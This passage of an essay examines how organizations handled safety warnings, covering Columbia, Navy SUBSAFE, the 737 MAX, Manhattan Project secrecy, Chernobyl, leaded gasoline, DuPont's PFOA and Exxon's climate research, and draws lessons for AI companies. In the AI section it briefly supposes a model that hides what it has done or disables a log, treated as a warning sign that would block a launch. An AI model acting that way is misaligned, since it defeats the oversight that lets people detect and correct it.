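NASA was also working toward a fixed date. After large cost overruns on the International Space Station, the agency's leaders had promised to launch Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core, on February 19, 2004. Headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to the day. In December 2002 managers told NASA's administrator that the launch would most probably fall between March 19 and April 19, but that the target remained February 19. The date combined publicity pressure with a short funding horizon, since NASA had to show that it could keep to a budget and a schedule before it could ask for more money.

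The board wrote that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. No document shows a manager turning down the pictures because of Node 2. The stronger evidence is that the schedule had no slack left, so any finding that foam was dangerous would have made it impossible to keep.

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a strong, independent safety organization. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's headquarters safety office had little authority and that the shuttle program decided how much safety work to pay for at each center, so the safety staff's budgets depended on the program they were checking. At Johnson Space Center, one division chief advised the program on safety and was also responsible for the supposedly independent review of that work before each launch. Of 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy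 the vehicle and kill the crew, 3,233 were flying under waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

### The Navy's submarines

The board contrasted NASA with SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that keeps submarines watertight and able to surface after flooding. The Navy set it up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Three groups have to agree before a submarine goes to sea. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule, a separate technical authority controls the engineering requirements, and a third group checks that the work meets them, so a program manager who is running late can't waive a requirement alone.

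The board also found that the Navy granted few exceptions and trained its people on past accidents. The Navy's nuclear reactor program had taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the Challenger accident, while NASA made little use of it to train its own engineers. As Warwick reported, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said the organizational cause of the Columbia accident was the loss of NASA's checks and balances, and the board recommended an independent engineering authority much like the Navy's.

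Sullivan told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the following forty years it lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which the SUBSAFE program had never certified. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, counts the *Scorpion* as covered by the program and blames its loss on a shortened overhaul. Sullivan was responsible for the program's technical requirements, so he was in a good position to know, but he also had a reason to defend its record. Either way, the improvement is large. Some of it must come from better submarines, because the earlier period includes boats from the First World War.

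NASA knew about SUBSAFE before it lost Columbia. According to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), a joint NASA-Navy team studied the program in the second half of 2002 and issued an interim report on December 20, less than four weeks before Columbia launched. The study came too late to change how NASA supervised that flight.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The same conflict of interest appears in a private company. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

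The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that Boeing had been under heavy pressure to catch up with a new Airbus model that was already winning orders, and that managers on the program had a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In 2013 its staff noted that describing the MCAS software as a new function might lead to more certification work and training, and decided to present it to outsiders as part of an existing system. Boeing also knew that in a 2012 simulator session a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and that he considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared this finding with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

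The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. When Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The results don't show how strong the pressure was or whether it affected the MAX in particular. But Boeing ran the survey almost two years before the first crash, so hindsight can't have influenced the answers, and someone at Boeing had already asked about the pressure and received worrying results.

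The FAA, Boeing's regulator, also didn't act decisively on a risk estimate. After the first 737 MAX crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

### What inquiries leave out

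Each of these inquiries began with a disaster, so it started with a case where the warning turned out to be right. Nobody appoints a commission to study a flight that landed safely after managers overrode an engineer's objection. Suppose managers override a safety objection before 40 of every 100 launches, and two of the 100 end in disaster for reasons unrelated to the objections. The chance that at least one of the disasters followed an overridden objection is 64%. Investigators would find that objection, and it would look like the cause even though it was unrelated.

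Feynman examined Challenger's main engines, which had worked perfectly, to see whether NASA had treated them more carefully than the boosters. He thought the engineering was generally good, but found the same gradual loosening of standards. After turbine blades cracked, NASA set their time limit at a running time that had already produced a crack, and then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. Finding the same habits in the engines makes it less likely that the commission found them in the boosters only because it was looking for them. They can also exist in a part that never fails, so finding them in an organization is a poor guide to when it will have an accident.

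Hindsight affects witnesses too. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, had heard before the launch that some people at Thiokol were worried about the cold, but he didn't pass this on. He told the commission that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. He may well have believed that, but he said it after seven people had died and a week of testimony on O-rings. The commission's claim that officials would very likely have stopped the launch if they had known more rests largely on such statements. Boisjoly's 1985 memo is better evidence because he wrote it before the accident. But investigators chose it from thousands of documents, many of which warned of problems that never occurred.

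The comparison between Challenger and Columbia is the most useful evidence here on organizational form. After Challenger in 1986, NASA replaced its managers, redesigned the booster joint and reorganized its safety offices. The Columbia accident involved different hardware and mostly different people, but in both cases the program was behind a public schedule, had accepted earlier damage as normal and made engineers prove that there was a danger. This suggests that the cause lay in the organization rather than in particular managers. However, the evidence comes from a single organization, which also flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a shuttle.

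### Applying the lessons to AI

Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from disasters like these and believe the AI industry hasn't learned them. Organizations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush, and discourage people from reporting bad news. They also assume that a system is safe because each part is, and blame operators for failures that the design made likely. The paper matches each lesson to a practice in AI, such as treating a good score on a safety benchmark as proof that a product is safe, or running safety reviews that can't stop a release. These matches are plausible, but Kroll and colleagues chose the disasters to illustrate the lessons, so these cases don't show how often companies with the same habits avoid disaster. They acknowledge a similar limit, that the absence of an accident doesn't prove a safety practice works.

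They are skeptical of some easy remedies. Appointing an official critic does little if colleagues treat the criticism as a formality, and the Challenger engineers were free to object, but their objection did not stop the launch. They think the organization has to agree in advance that a certain concern will be decisive, so that nobody has to argue about it again each time. Their example is the error budget, a practice used by teams that keep large websites running. A company decides how much downtime it will tolerate and stops adding features when it has used that up. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. Managers can still override the rule, but doing so is deliberately made difficult.

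One objection is that AI's hazards are less well understood than those of rockets or aircraft. Thiokol's engineers could cut pieces out of an O-ring and measure when it stopped sealing, and SUBSAFE protects against flooding, which sailors have understood for centuries. Nobody can yet measure how much odd behavior a model can show in testing before it becomes dangerous. An error budget works because minutes of downtime are easy to count, but there is no equivalent unit for a model that hides what it has done.

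Kroll and colleagues reply that AI isn't as exceptional as its developers think. Complicated software has always surprised the people who built it, and safety engineering has methods for systems that can fail even when every part works as specified. They concede that it is an open question whether those methods need to change for systems that learn their behavior from data. They also reject the focus on hypothetical future AI in favor of harms that are already happening, so their argument is stronger for today's products than for a much more capable model that fails in some new way.

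Challenger also weakens the objection, because the O-rings weren't well understood either. Feynman complained that managers behaved as if they understood the erosion when they didn't. Not understanding the mechanism was a reason to stop flying, and the engineers didn't need a theory of the joint to say that they had no experience below 53°F. An AI company could set similar limits, such as refusing to launch a model that has disabled a log until someone can explain why it did so. Such a rule doesn't require a full science of AI behavior, but it only works for warning signs that someone has thought of in advance.

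## Records of secret nuclear programs

Unlike NASA and Boeing, which did much of their work in view of the press and Congress, the people who built the first atomic bombs and the Soviet Union's power reactors worked largely in secret. Their declassified records show more closely how secrecy affects warnings.

An organization can keep secrets from outsiders, for example with confidentiality agreements, without compartmentalizing information among its own staff. Secrecy toward outsiders shuts out people who might question a risk that insiders have got used to. Compartmentalization may keep workers from recognizing a danger because they don't know what they are handling.

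### Los Alamos and the rest of the project

The Manhattan Project, the US program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the Army, relied on both kinds of secrecy. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs, could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors, and needed Groves's permission to travel between sites.

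Separate groups did the early work on the bomb's design. Los Alamos Science (1983) quotes David Hawkins, the official historian of Los Alamos, who wrote that the lack of a single organization in one place had "seriously hampered" the work. In 1943 the designers moved to a new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. He started a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, recounts that Groves complained about how much people were discussing there, and that Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade any discussion of production schedules, or of engineering details at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that was separating uranium for the bomb.

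Los Alamos was therefore closed to outsiders but fairly open among its scientists. Richard Feynman, who later examined the shuttle engines for the Challenger commission, was a young group leader there. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he describes the effect of extending this openness to junior staff. The Army had assigned young soldiers with engineering talent to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain that they were calculating how a bomb would explode. They began working nights and inventing better methods, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

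Feynman gave all the credit to the explanation. But the group had also just replaced a supervisor who was neglecting it to play with the machines, and had learned to run several problems at once, so knowing the purpose can explain only part of the ninefold increase. The story also rests on Feynman's memory some thirty years later.

### Green water at Oak Ridge

Feynman also gives the clearest case of compartmentalization creating a physical danger. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring uranium 235, the explosive kind of uranium. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to see why, although the Army wanted to keep Los Alamos's knowledge at Los Alamos. At the plant, he saw men wheeling a tank of green water, which was dissolved uranium. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. When they said they would, he raised the possibility that it would explode.

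The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much purified material at once. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium far more effectively, so a much smaller amount dissolved in water can start a chain reaction and kill the people nearby with radiation. The physicists at Los Alamos knew this but didn't know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium, and the workers at Oak Ridge didn't know that the uranium they stored could start a chain reaction. Because nobody had both pieces of information, even conscientious people couldn't notice the problem.

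Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe amounts and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall, which Segrè had missed. A colonel wanted him to give the staff rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow such rules unless they understood them. He added, using a line Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were given the explanation. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

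The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. Feynman couldn't read the blueprints they showed him, so he pointed at a symbol to find out whether it was a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he was right, so it seems that even an informed team had missed a valve that could cause a buildup.

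Feynman told this as a funny story in which he was the hero, and the dialogue is surely polished, but the physics is sound. He remembered that a chain reaction needs perhaps a hundredth as much uranium in water as in bare metal. Modern values are about 50 kilograms for a bare metal sphere and a little over 0.8 kilograms in solution, or about a sixtieth. In 1958 enriched uranium solution did collect in a drum at Oak Ridge, and the resulting chain reaction irradiated eight workers. The danger was real, although no other witness confirms how the colonel reached his decision.

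### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would heat the air around them until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, soon calculated that this wouldn't happen.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report. A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists deliberately overstated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react about as readily as they could. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken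 the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of material, whereas the bomb in the first test, Trinity, fissioned about one kilogram in July 1945. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started."

People inside a secret project noticed a danger, raised it and got a careful answer, which is good evidence that a project can keep secrets from outsiders and still examine technical concerns. It is weaker evidence that anyone would have acted on bad news, because the calculation allowed the work to continue. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, recalled in the 1950s that he had thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The writer Pearl Buck reported after interviewing him that he would have stopped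 if the chance had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a chance. The only evidence that Compton would have stopped the project is therefore recollection.

The report is also dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so it may not match the reasoning people relied on before the test. It ends by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who knew little nuclear physics, wrote to Bethe with a similar worry about exploding a bomb under water. Like any outsider, he couldn't check the secret calculations.

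In 1954 a similar community of weapon designers did make a serious mistake. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that they expected the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing, but it supplied much of the extra explosive power. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. In 1946 the physicists had looked for the most dangerous assumption they could make about nitrogen, but the Bravo designers apparently didn't do the same for lithium. The ignition calculation is therefore a good model for handling a danger that somebody has already identified, but it offers little reassurance about dangers nobody has noticed.

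### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

By the spring of 1945 much of the Chicago laboratory's work was finished, and some of its scientists had time to think about what would happen to the bomb. In June a committee under the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race and destroy the world's trust in the United States. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, told the government they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and the committee advising on the bomb's use kept to its recommendation to use it against Japan.

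In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and it reached Groves on July 25. Groves held it until August 1, then passed it to the secretary of war's office. No record shows that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. At Los Alamos, Teller decided not to circulate the petition, and he later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it. If Teller's account is right, Oppenheimer discouraged open discussion of politics even though he had defended open discussion of physics.

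The government's advisers considered and rejected the Franck committee's proposal, but the petition probably never reached the president. Secrecy made this more likely, because the scientists couldn't legally go to a newspaper, and few members of Congress knew that the project existed. The scientists could lawfully reach the president only through the officers whose plan they opposed. Faster delivery might not have changed anything, since the order to use the bomb went out on the day the petition reached Groves.

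Physicists can calculate whether air can burn, but whether to bomb a city to end a war was a decision for elected leaders, so it would be unfair to treat both outcomes simply as failures to listen. The scientists themselves also disagreed about the bombing. In a July poll of 150 people at Chicago, 46% wanted a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15% wanted the most effective military use. Compton took the larger group's answer as support for using the bomb, although some of its members may have meant something much closer to Franck's proposal.

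### Two deaths from one plutonium core

Feynman's remedy at Oak Ridge was to tell people what they were handling. That remedy has limits, because two people at Los Alamos died even though they knew exactly what they were working with.

On August 21, 1945, a few days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy metal bricks around a plutonium core to measure how close it came to a chain reaction. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the core. He was working at night with only a guard in the room, against the rules. He dropped a brick onto the pile, received a massive dose of radiation and died 25 days later.

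Nine months later, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He was lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over it, holding the edge up with a screwdriver. He had left out the spacers that would have stopped the half-sphere from closing. When the screwdriver slipped, Slotin knocked the beryllium off at once, but he died nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived the accident. The laboratory then stopped doing this kind of work by hand and switched to remote control from a safe distance.

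Slotin was among the most experienced people in the world at this experiment and had done it many times without harm, so his accident fits normalization of deviance much better than ignorance. A wartime deadline doesn't explain the deaths either, because the fighting was over. The seven informed witnesses didn't prevent the accident, perhaps because they assumed that the expert knew what he was doing. Remote controls were a better remedy than another warning because they protected even people who no longer feared the experiment.

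### What the operators at Chernobyl didn't know

On April 26, 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its emergency electricity supply. That August, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the accident by an extremely unlikely series of rule violations. They also conceded some design flaws, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* noted. One was that steam bubbles in the cooling water could increase the reactor's power, which would make more steam. But they left out a flaw in the control rods.

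Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into a reactor should slow it down. In this type, the RBMK, each rod had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to fall, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the power there rose at first. If operators had raised nearly all the rods, the emergency shutdown button could increase the reactor's power for several seconds before reducing it.

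The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised the first report by the panel that had coined the term "safety culture". The panel made the revision after a Soviet commission found how much people had known before the accident.

In November 1975, an accident at the Leningrad plant, which was the first plant of this type, damaged the core and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. The next year, experts appointed by the responsible ministry understood that the reactor's design was at fault and discussed adding a faster shutdown system. Nobody told the people running the other plants the real causes.

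The Leningrad accident led to a new rule that operators had to shut down the reactor if fewer than the equivalent of 15 rods were in the core. But Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere understood this rule as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core. They didn't know that the number of rods also affected whether the emergency shutdown would work. Feynman had refused to give Oak Ridge this kind of unexplained rule. The instrument that calculated the equivalent number of rods was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update.

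In late 1983, engineers measured the rod effect directly while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and reactor 4 at Chernobyl. The institute that supervised the science called the effect extremely dangerous. The chief designer wrote to all the plants that he intended to limit how many rods operators could fully raise. Nobody put the limit into the operating rules, and the panel wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten."

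These failures need different explanations. The failure after Leningrad was compartmentalization, because officials kept the cause from staff. After Ignalina, engineers noticed the problem and raised it, and a letter reached every plant, so secrecy was not the main obstacle. People generally believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and nobody made sure that the designer did what he had promised. The regulator, which had been part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design until 1984, wasn't independent enough to force him. Officials announced the main repairs, including keeping the rods farther inside the core, less than six weeks after the explosion, so they had evidently known what to do.

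The panel's revised judgment of the operators was milder:

| What the operators did | The panel in 1986 | The panel in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor at 200 megawatts | Safety rules forbade running below 700 | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Turned off the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which they had; leaving it off for 11 hours showed a poor safety culture |
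| Blocked the automatic shutdown for when both turbines stop | The shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Raised too many rods | A violation | A violation, and more dangerous than the panel had realized |

The panel still considered the operators' critical actions badly misjudged, and was harshest about their changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. It also wasn't certain that the rods finally caused the explosion. Nikolai Shteynberg, who led the Soviet commission, had worked at Chernobyl and may have sympathized with its staff. But he also had a reason to check his facts carefully, since he recalled in an interview with Nuclear Engineering International a warning that his inquiry could have serious political consequences.

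Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, thought the panel was still too hard on the staff. In a reply in Nuclear Engineering International, he ridiculed the idea that somebody should have explained the reactor's dangers to them. He argued that if a reactor can explode in conditions operators can't avoid, the only answer is to forbid running it. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but he identified a fair limit to Feynman's point. Explaining a hazard helps people work around it, but it can also become an excuse for not removing it.

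Secrecy toward outsiders caused a separate harm. Western analysts who tried to model the explosion from the data released in Vienna found that the Soviet explanation didn't account for the size of the surge. Some proposed the rod effect, which Soviet experts acknowledged in 1987. Outsiders with incomplete data had found a flaw that insiders had left uncorrected since 1983, which suggests that an outside review before the accident could have found it too.

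### The case for secrecy

Groves had good reason to fear spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Open discussion among scientists increased what a spy like Fuchs could learn, although Fuchs already learned a great deal from his own work. Keeping technicians out of the colloquium didn't stop David Greenglass, an Army machinist, from passing on sketches of parts made in his workshop. Compartmentalization probably limited what each spy knew, but these cases can't show by how much.

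Because the project was secret, it also faced no pressure from the press, but it still had deadlines. Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked, so Groves pushed for a test by mid-July. An AI company that stopped announcing launch dates could likewise face a deadline set by an investor or a government customer.

The records give little support to the idea that secrecy slows a race. Feynman joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany was far behind, but its secrecy let that fear grow. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that don't know each other's capabilities are often more careful, but the model doesn't include teams that badly overestimate their rivals. American secrecy also revealed the project to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. In 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped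 publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that a secret project was under way and urged Stalin to start one.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that safety information can itself be dangerous. At Oak Ridge, Feynman explained part of how a bomb works, and the colonel passed this on only to the people who handled the uranium. A government AI project could likewise share a dangerous test result only with the staff who need it. It would still require outside reviewers with clearance to see the result. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes protected channels for dissent in such a project.

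## Archives of industrial research labs

The Manhattan Project was a wartime effort with a test due by July 1945. Some large companies have instead funded research for decades, without such deadlines and with considerable freedom to publish. If short funding horizons harm safety, these companies' labs should have handled danger unusually well. Lawsuits have made many of their internal papers public, so we can check whether they did.

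### What long funding bought

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which for much of the twentieth century had a regulated monopoly on long-distance telephone calls in the United States. AT&T could recover research costs through phone bills, so the labs' budget didn't depend on next year's products. Managers kept the research department apart from the departments that developed equipment. Natelson (2018), a physicist who worked there from 1998 to 2000, recalls in the memoir *Looking back on the Schön affair* that staff spent much of their time on problems of commercial value, but that managers often encouraged them to also do fundamental research.

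They also published freely. *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* (Tsao, 2025) attributes this to AT&T's monopoly, which let the company be altruistic with discoveries such as the transistor and Claude Shannon's theory of information. AT&T also had a legal reason to share, since a 1956 antitrust settlement required it to license its existing patents for free.

Long-term funding gave researchers time to investigate results they couldn't explain. In 1964 two Bell Labs radio astronomers, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, picked up a faint hiss in an antenna in New Jersey that looked like an equipment fault. They spent about a year ruling out causes, including the droppings of pigeons that had nested in the antenna, before they learned that the hiss was radiation left over from the Big Bang. The engineer with the eleven odd runs also has a signal that looks like a fault, but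 she has only a week to investigate it.

Xerox, which made most of its money from photocopiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, across the country from its headquarters. Within a few years, PARC's staff had built the laser printer, the Ethernet network, and a personal computer with windows and a mouse. Xerox made a fortune from the printer but didn't sell a comparable computer until 1981, at more than $16,000, and other companies took most of that market. The usual explanation is that executives were too far from the lab to understand what its staff had built. This view partly reflects hindsight, because the parts were still very expensive in the 1970s. But if this explanation is right, the distance that protected researchers from product schedules also made it harder for them to influence the company.

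Histories of these labs are mostly about invention, so they are only indirect evidence on safety. Gilliam's *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs* describes how Thomas Edison's team rejected more than 6,000 specimens of plant fiber for the light bulb, and argues that companies with little time before their money runs out can pursue only certain kinds of research. Tsao proposes renewing funding for new corporate labs based on their discoveries. Neither examines what happened when a lab found that a product was dangerous. Bell Labs developed fault tree analysis, a method for working out which combinations of failures could cause an accident, but it did so for an Air Force missile program, so the example doesn't show how a company responds to bad news about its own product. Companies whose scientists found a hazard provide better evidence on that.

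### Leaded gasoline

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it, and DuPont made most of it. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley took time off in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning.

In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began hallucinating and became violent, and five died. A company doctor, Thompson, told reporters he didn't know what had happened. According to Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, Thompson was feigning ignorance, since he chaired a committee of doctors from Standard Oil, General Motors and DuPont that was already investigating earlier deaths at a General Motors plant in Ohio and a DuPont plant in New Jersey. By the following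 spring, about fifteen workers had died at the three companies' plants. Casualty counts from the time aren't fully reliable. Almost everyone believed that Joseph Leslie, a Bayway worker, had died, but he had survived with severe injuries, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*.

The companies had also begun to look at the danger to the public. A list of company papers under the heading *Progress Report of Tetraethyl Lead Committee* (1925) includes autopsies of poisoned workers and a General Motors study of lead building up in garages.

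Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* shows that the controversy over leaded gasoline began well before the 1970s, when it is commonly thought to have started. Press coverage quickly led several cities and states to ban the fuel, and in May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales while the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington. There, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust would slowly poison people in the streets. Industry executives answered that engines needed lead, although General Motors' own researchers had run engines on gasoline mixed with alcohol. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, said the company would give up the fuel if anyone proved a real danger, but not because people feared one. Thiokol's engineers were likewise expected to prove the danger on the night before the Challenger launch.

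The original safety tests couldn't settle the question. General Motors had paid the federal Bureau of Mines to run them, and the bureau had agreed to submit its results for the company's approval before publication. Critics quoted in The World, a New York newspaper, complained that the tests might have been influenced.

The Surgeon General then asked seven outside experts for a statement on the hazard, if possible by January 1. In *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer experience and wider use might show harm that they had been unable to detect. They had worked for about seven months on an illness that might take decades to appear. They wanted the government to continue the research, but industry paid for it instead, and Kehoe did nearly all of it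 for some forty years. He found lead in people who never handled the fuel and concluded that a certain amount was natural and harmless, but these people had also been exposed to lead pollution. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount.

The concern for workers passed all four stages, but only after deaths and press coverage. The companies enclosed the manufacturing process, and fatal poisonings became much rarer. The concern for the public failed at the last stage in 1926, when the government let sales resume without funding the research its experts wanted. Kehoe's laboratory had ample long-term funding, but it came from companies that needed reassuring results. After 1926, his results made the harm harder to notice.

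### DuPont and PFOA

In 1951, DuPont began using the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. The company had its own toxicology laboratory, Haskell, to study the health effects of its products. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examined 39 internal documents from DuPont and 3M, DuPont's PFOA supplier. The table combines the paper's findings with those of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

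| Date | What DuPont learned | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses | Its chief toxicologist advised handling them "with extreme care"; the company didn't publish the result |
| 1978 | About 60% of 31 exposed workers had borderline liver readings | Had samples retested, then used the laboratory with the wider definition of "normal" |
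| 1981 | Two of eight pregnancies among exposed workers ended in babies with eye defects, and a third baby had the chemical in its cord blood | Moved women away from the chemical, but told staff it knew of no evidence that C8 caused birth defects |
| 1987–1991 | Tap water near the plant exceeded DuPont's own guideline | Didn't send EPA the tap-water results |
| 1994 | An internal report recommended evaluating less toxic replacements | American manufacturers eliminated PFOA from emissions and products by the end of 2015 |
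| 1997 | EPA asked for all known toxicological information | Sent some, without the 1981 blood results |

American law requires chemical companies to tell EPA immediately about any substantial risk. EPA learned of DuPont's 1981 blood results on March 6, 2001, nearly twenty years late, according to the agency's memo explaining its settlement with the company (EPA, 2013). The results came from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained them while suing DuPont.

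DuPont settled in 2005 for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of environmental projects. A spokesperson said in *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) that the company admitted no liability and had interpreted the reporting rules differently from EPA. DuPont was also prepared to argue that the human data only confirmed animal results it had already given EPA. EPA considered the human data highly significant because it had none of its own. But it accepted much less than the theoretical maximum of $184 million for that one violation, partly because a judge might have found that the time limit for penalties had run out.

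Gaber and colleagues report that DuPont earned about $1 billion a year from products that depended on the chemical. The penalty was less than four days of that revenue, or about $1,400 for each day DuPont withheld the blood results. Still, EPA noticed that other companies began sending in much more health information after it filed the case.

An early warning can be serious even if some of its details turn out to be wrong. In 2011 and 2012, a panel of independent scientists, which DuPont had to fund under another settlement, linked PFOA to kidney and testicular cancer, among other conditions. The panel found no probable link to birth defects, so the two cases in 1981 may have been a coincidence. DuPont couldn't have known that then, and eight pregnancies were far too few to show whether PFOA caused birth defects.

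The company's scientists noticed the hazard and raised it, and managers took it seriously enough to move the women. The process failed at the fourth stage, when managers acted to protect some of their staff but did little for the neighbors, who went on drinking the water without knowing what was in it. Regulators didn't have the results either, so nobody outside the company could make it do more.

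The 39 documents are a small and one-sided sample, since Bilott's side collected them to win a lawsuit. They are good evidence of what particular people at DuPont knew on particular dates, but poor evidence of how often Haskell's warnings led the company to change a product.

### Exxon's climate research

Exxon began studying global warming in the late 1970s, when oil profits were high. For a few years it measured carbon dioxide aboard one of its supertankers. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares 16 temperature projections in company memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003 with the warming that followed.

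The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in projections by academic and government scientists. Between 63 and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on how one counts variants of the same forecast and whether one allows for differences in emissions. A projection counted as accurate if it differed from the observed warming by no more than the margin of error, so a vague forecast could pass more easily than a precise one. A second measure, which avoids that problem, gives 100% to a perfect forecast and 0% to one no better than assuming no warming. The models that Exxon's scientists built or ran themselves averaged 72%, compared with 38 to 66% for the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988.

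A 1982 briefing that graphed one of the better forecasts circulated widely among Exxon's management, and a manager showed the same graph at a company conference in 1984. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change in 2013.

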